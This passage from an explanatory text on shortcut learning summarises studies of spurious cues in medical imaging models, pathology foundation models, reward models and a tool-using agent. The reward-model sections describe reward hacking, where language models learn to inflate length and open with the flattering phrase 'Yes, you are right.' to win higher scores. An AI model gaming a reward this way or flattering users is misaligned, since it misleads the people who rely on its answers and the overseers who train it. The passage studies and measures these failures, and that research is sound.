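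### Hospital identity in chest X-rays

The two-hospital example simplifies a real case. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on X-rays from two US hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested them on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of scans were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

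A network trained on scans from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on the two hospital systems' combined test data, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's scans alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. Networks trained on a single system did about as well on that system's scans (0.802 and 0.750). Ranking every Mount Sinai scan above every NIH scan, without examining the lungs, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data, so the network's high combined score came largely from telling the hospitals apart.

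Another network identified which of the two hospital systems a scan came from in more than 99.9% of cases. The metal token that technicians place on the patient was a strong clue, but covering it would not have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH scans into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. A network could also distinguish scans from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and its emergency department without error. The two used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% compared with 32.8%). Balancing by hospital would therefore leave the department as a cue for pneumonia.

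Zech and colleagues also tested the effect of balancing. They drew five samples of 20,000 patients, half from each system, with the same overall pneumonia rate of 5% but different rates at the two systems.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two systems | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
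| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The balanced network did worst on the original systems and best in Indiana, as the theory predicts. The size of its advantage in Indiana is uncertain because only 39 scans there showed pneumonia. The balanced network's 95% confidence interval, 0.645 to 0.819, overlaps those of the other four.

The network trained on all the unbalanced data scored 0.815 in Indiana, higher than the network trained on balanced data. The full dataset had about 15,900 pneumonia scans, while the balanced sample had about 1,000 patients with pneumonia, so this result doesn't show that balancing is harmful. It does illustrate how much data subsampling can discard. The study didn't test an invariance penalty.

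*Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a later systematic review, reports that models still lost up to 24% of their specificity, the share of healthy people they correctly clear, at new hospitals. Training on data from several centres improved generalization, but Zech and colleagues' results are a reason to compare the centres' disease rates before pooling their data.

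### COVID-19 scans whose source gave away the label

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers took positive scans from one collection and negative scans from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design with 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. Their networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on scans from Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did much worse on scans from elsewhere, even though its positive and negative images came from the same region.

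Heatmaps showed that the networks used the letters marking a patient's left or right side, as well as arrows and the edges of the image. Swapping these letters between positive and negative scans changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size did. Moving the shoulders to the top edge of the image raised the predicted odds, because patients' positions differed between the sources.

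Neither balancing nor an invariance penalty can correct data like these. Two of the four groups are empty, so resampling cannot balance them. All patients with the same diagnosis come from one source, so a penalty cannot compare them across sources. A penalty that removes all information about the source also removes the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues make this last point about domain adaptation, a family of methods that learn features independent of the source. They recommend collecting and processing all scans in a way that matches the intended patients.

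More careful data collection seems to help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each detect one kind of shortcut. They detected differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative scans in COVIDx, an early open dataset, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Those three may still contain cues that the classifiers were not designed to detect.

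Testing at another hospital doesn't reveal every shortcut either. DeGrave and colleagues found the same difference in positioning in the Spanish data, so some of the performance that remained there may have come from that shortcut.

### Age, race and sex as cues

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is one of the few medical comparisons that tuned all methods equally. The cues were the patient's age, race and sex instead of the hospital. The researchers trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from Boston, using six methods with 12 combinations of settings each. The methods included ordinary training, resampling by group, GroupDRO, and the two adversarial penalties DANN and CDANN.

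They measured a *fairness gap*, the difference between two demographic groups in how often a network misses illness. If we treat the hospitals in the two-hospital example as the groups, the marker rule has a gap of 100 percentage points, because it misses none of the ill patients at A and all of them at B.

To measure how much demographic information the networks encoded, the researchers froze each network's features and trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's demographic group from them. Networks whose features allowed more accurate predictions had larger fairness gaps, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.82 in the five cases reported in detail. This suggests that the networks used demographic information as a shortcut but doesn't prove it, since a network can encode a property without using it.

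On new patients from Boston, ordinary networks for detecting enlarged hearts had a gap of 20 percentage points between people aged 18–40 and those aged 80–100. Resampling reduced the gaps in some cases. GroupDRO and DANN could close this age gap with little loss of overall AUC.

The results were less consistent on five outside datasets from the US, Spain and Vietnam. For five of the 16 combinations of task and cue, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. For three more, smaller gaps in Boston went with smaller gaps elsewhere, but only weakly. For each method, the researchers chose the network with the smallest gap in Boston and compared its gap elsewhere with that of the fairest available network. DANN came closest to the fairest network on average over 42 combinations of dataset, task and cue. Choosing networks whose features revealed the least about demographics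 worked better than choosing those with the smallest gap in Boston.

This evidence favors a penalty over resampling when the aim is equal error rates at new hospitals, but the reported p-value of about 10⁻¹¹⁷ overstates its strength. A rank test on 42 combinations can't produce a value that small, so the test probably compared repeated resamples of the same results. DANN's advantage is also hard to explain from the causal analysis, because the fairness gap compares patients with the same diagnosis, which is closer to what CDANN penalizes.

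Fairer networks had lower precision and larger differences in calibration between groups when the task was to recognize scans without any abnormality. Yang and colleagues add that demographic information is not always spurious, because sex, for example, directly affects the risk of breast cancer. They let whoever deploys the model decide whether to use it.

### Site signatures in pathology models

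In pathology, many developers now start from a *foundation model*, a large network pretrained on tissue images whose features can serve many tasks. Laboratories differ in their stains and scanners, and these differences leave traces in the features. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured the traces with a robustness index. For each image, they found the 50 others with the most similar features, then calculated over all images

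robustness index = neighbours with the same tissue or cancer type / neighbours from the same medical centre.

If 30 of the 50 neighbours share the cancer type and 40 share the centre, the index is 0.75. Of ten models, only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. The lowest score the researchers discuss is 0.74, for Phikon-v2. A simple classifier trained on Phikon-v2's features identified the centre for 99.3% of images and the cancer type for 83.0%.

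De Jong and colleagues also showed that these traces cause errors. They classified each image by its nearest neighbours and examined the neighbours that led to wrong answers. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the image's own centre, whereas 20% would be expected if the centre had no influence.

Simple corrections have helped only partly. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues evaluated 20 models and found that robustness correlated with the amount of pretraining data (0.692). Standardizing stain colours and also correcting features for differences between centres did not eliminate the loss of performance across centres.

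In 2026, researchers turned to fine-tuning the models themselves. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) covers ten models and uses PathoROB, a benchmark with 28 tissue and cancer classes from 34 centres. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports results on the same benchmark. Contrastive training uses an invariance loss that rewards similar features for matching images and different features for others. It raised every model's average robustness index by between 0.048 and 0.366, to around 0.9 in many cases. PathoROB's index has a maximum of 1, so these values aren't comparable with those of de Jong and colleagues. But on one of the benchmark's three datasets, neighbouring images shared the correct class slightly less often after fine-tuning in every model.

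A high average can hide failures on individual images. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) calculates a separate margin for each image, which is negative when site or processing differences outweigh biological similarity. Every tested model that works on small image tiles had negative margins for some images.

These scores describe the features, not the decisions of a particular classifier. A low index is therefore a warning, and a developer still needs to test the finished classifier.

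### Length and flattery in reward models

Developers of language models often train a *reward model* to score answers. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. If the scores are *r*₁ and *r*₂, the usual model gives the first response a probability of

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)))

of being preferred. A score difference of 1.39 thus corresponds to 80%. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. This second step can amplify a spurious cue, because the language model learns to produce whatever feature raises the score.

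Response length is the best-known cue. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, point out that if 80% of the preferred responses are longer, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting words, much as the marker rule does by using the hospital's marker. In their training data of 700,000 pairs from eight public sources, the preferred response was longer about 60% of the time.

Their remedy adds data that weaken this link. For each prompt, they randomly select two other prompts and take both responses to each. The original prompt then has two on-topic responses and four off-topic ones. Each on-topic response is labeled as better than every off-topic one, which adds eight pairs. The six possible pairs of off-topic responses count as ties.

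In the eight new pairs, both on-topic responses win, including the one that people had rejected, so length doesn't predict the winner. Counting the original pair, the longer response wins (60% + 8 × 50%)/9, or about 51%, of the time. This is close to the result of joint balancing but requires no list of cues, because the same argument applies to bold type, stock phrases or any other property that doesn't depend on the prompt.

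Liu and colleagues took a random half of the new pairs and kept those on which an ordinary reward model's probability was wrong by at least 0.2. This resembles Just Train Twice, which trains a second model on data that repeats the examples a first model got wrong. If the first model favours long responses, many of its errors will be pairs in which the shorter response should win. In the final data, the preferred responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones.

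The new reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Most of the gain came from difficult conversations (51.5% to 65.6%), while accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues then used each reward model to train a language model, and added ODIN, a loss-based method, for comparison. ODIN scores quality and length separately and penalizes any correlation between the quality score and length.

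| Reward model | Win rate against GPT-4 | Win rate adjusted for length | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.1% | 33.5% | 2,416 | 7.27 |
| ODIN | 37.1% | 48.3% | 1,559 | 8.39 |
| Added pairs | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 | 8.31 |

Both remedies shortened the responses and improved the length-adjusted win rate. The added pairs did better on both win rates, while ODIN scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations. This directly compares a data remedy with a loss-based one, but it covers only one penalty, designed for one cue. The published table also gives no variation between training runs.

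The added pairs never compare two on-topic responses, so they can't correct a preference for responses that agree with the user's opinion. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, generate pairs that could fill this gap. They ask a language model which qualities should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and create responses that differ in one of these qualities. They also add ties between responses that differ mainly in superficial ways.

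### An MMD penalty on reward models

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, instead add an MMD penalty to the reward model's loss. They group responses into bins by the value of the cue, such as length, and penalize differences between the bins. One version compares all responses, while a conditional version compares preferred responses only with other preferred ones, and rejected responses only with other rejected ones.

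Their flattery test used 1,727 examples in which the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred response 80% of the time and the rejected one 20%. They trained language models with each reward model and sampled 50 responses to every test prompt. With the ordinary reward model, all 50 responses contained the phrase for 92.7% of the prompts. That share was 62.6% with the penalty over all responses and 19.8% with the conditional penalty.

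The causal analysis explains this order. Wang and colleagues derived their penalty over all responses from a diagram in which the text causes the preference. But in this dataset they added the phrase according to which response was preferred, so the label caused the cue. The penalty that fits this causal direction compares responses with the same label. The experiment also covers only a narrow form of flattery. The user's suggested answer was correct, so the test measured the use of a stock phrase, not agreement with false claims.

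A second experiment used reviews in which every positive example mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The table averages the results over three concepts for each dataset. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on reviews that mention the concept, followed by the average size of the bias score, where zero is best.

| Reviews | Ordinary | Penalty over all responses | Conditional penalty |
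|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (restaurants) | 70.1 / 13.9 | 97.7 / 3.8 | 98.6 / 0.6 |
| IMDB (films) | 73.9 / 18.2 | 88.0 / 11.7 | 57.6 / 6.2 |
| Amazon (shoes) | 67.0 / 9.9 | 65.3 / 2.3 | 82.4 / 1.8 |

The conditional penalty had the lowest bias everywhere, but on the film reviews its accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from guessing. Guessing produces little bias because the output doesn't depend on the concept or anything else in the review. In a separate test of discrimination by age, race and gender, the penalty over all responses did better than the conditional one. A developer would therefore have to try both versions and check accuracy as well as bias.

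Wang and colleagues compared the penalties with ordinary reward models and, for length, with a simple deduction for long answers. They did not test balanced or added data, and their results can't be compared with those of Liu and colleagues, who used different language models, datasets and measures.

Work on both approaches has continued. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) distinguishes methods that weaken the influence of spurious attributes, such as Liu and colleagues' added pairs, from methods that strengthen that of intended attributes, such as Srivastava and colleagues' methods. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates a reward model's features into causal and non-causal parts. The resulting reward scores depended much less on length and flattery than those of strong earlier methods.

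### A tag that makes an agent search the web

AI agents choose actions as well as answers, so they can learn a shortcut for deciding which tool to use. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model that could search the web or run Python code. They trained it by reinforcement learning on 500 factual questions, which benefit from searching, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from code. The reward depended only on the final answer.

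In each experiment, every factual question carried the same tag and no mathematics problem did. One tag looked like a reference to a web index, another read "reference", and a third was an instruction about how to format the answer. None indicated whether a search was necessary. The researchers then tested the agent on mathematics problems from the difficult DeepMath collection and the easier GSM8K, with and without the tag. The table shows how often the agent searched.

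| Tag | DeepMath, with tag | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with tag | GSM8K, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web index | 22.6% | 2.7% | 40.1% | 0.9% |
| Reference | 9.5% | 1.8% | 21.3% | 1.2% |
| Answer format | 23.4% | 1.7% | 9.5% | 0.0% |

An agent trained without tags searched on at most 3.9% of these problems, even when the test problems had a tag. The shortcut can be hard to notice from the answers alone. With the web-index tag, the agent trained with tags searched on 40% of the GSM8K problems, but its accuracy was only 1.4 points lower than without the tag.

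Tags resembling code headers did not have the same effect. When the researchers put them on the mathematics problems in training, the agent ran little or no additional code on tagged factual questions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to competence, because accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training while accuracy on mathematics hardly changed. When they put the code-like tags on the factual questions instead, unnecessary searches rose by at most 3.5 points, so the tag's meaning also seems to matter. But with only two tools and two kinds of task, the experiments can't separate competence from other differences between searching and coding.

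The researchers also varied how strongly the answer-format tag predicted a factual question, which is in effect a test of balancing. The values below are the percentage-point increases in searches caused by the tag.

| Share of tagged training questions that were factual | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath | 21.7 | 12.1 | 11.7 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| GSM8K | 9.5 | 9.0 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

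Partial balancing was enough here because the effect had largely vanished at 70%. One likely reason is that the wording of a question already shows whether it is factual or mathematical, so the agent didn't need the tag. A cue that adds information, like the hospital marker, would remain useful at 70%. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the threshold holds for other tags and longer training.

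The proposed mitigation changes the reward instead. A second language model, GPT-5 Nano, judges whether each use of a tool was necessary. A correct answer earns 1 point, and each unnecessary use costs 0.5 points. With this change, the tag raised the search rate by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy on mathematics did not fall overall. The method requires a reliable judge but no knowledge of the cue. The published results cover only mathematics problems, where an agent that never searched would also look successful, so they don't show whether the agent still searches when it should.

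Yang and colleagues didn't test an invariance penalty, and they ran each experiment with only one random seed. They also planted the tags themselves, so the study shows that reinforcement learning can produce this shortcut, but it doesn't show how often deployed agents have learned one.
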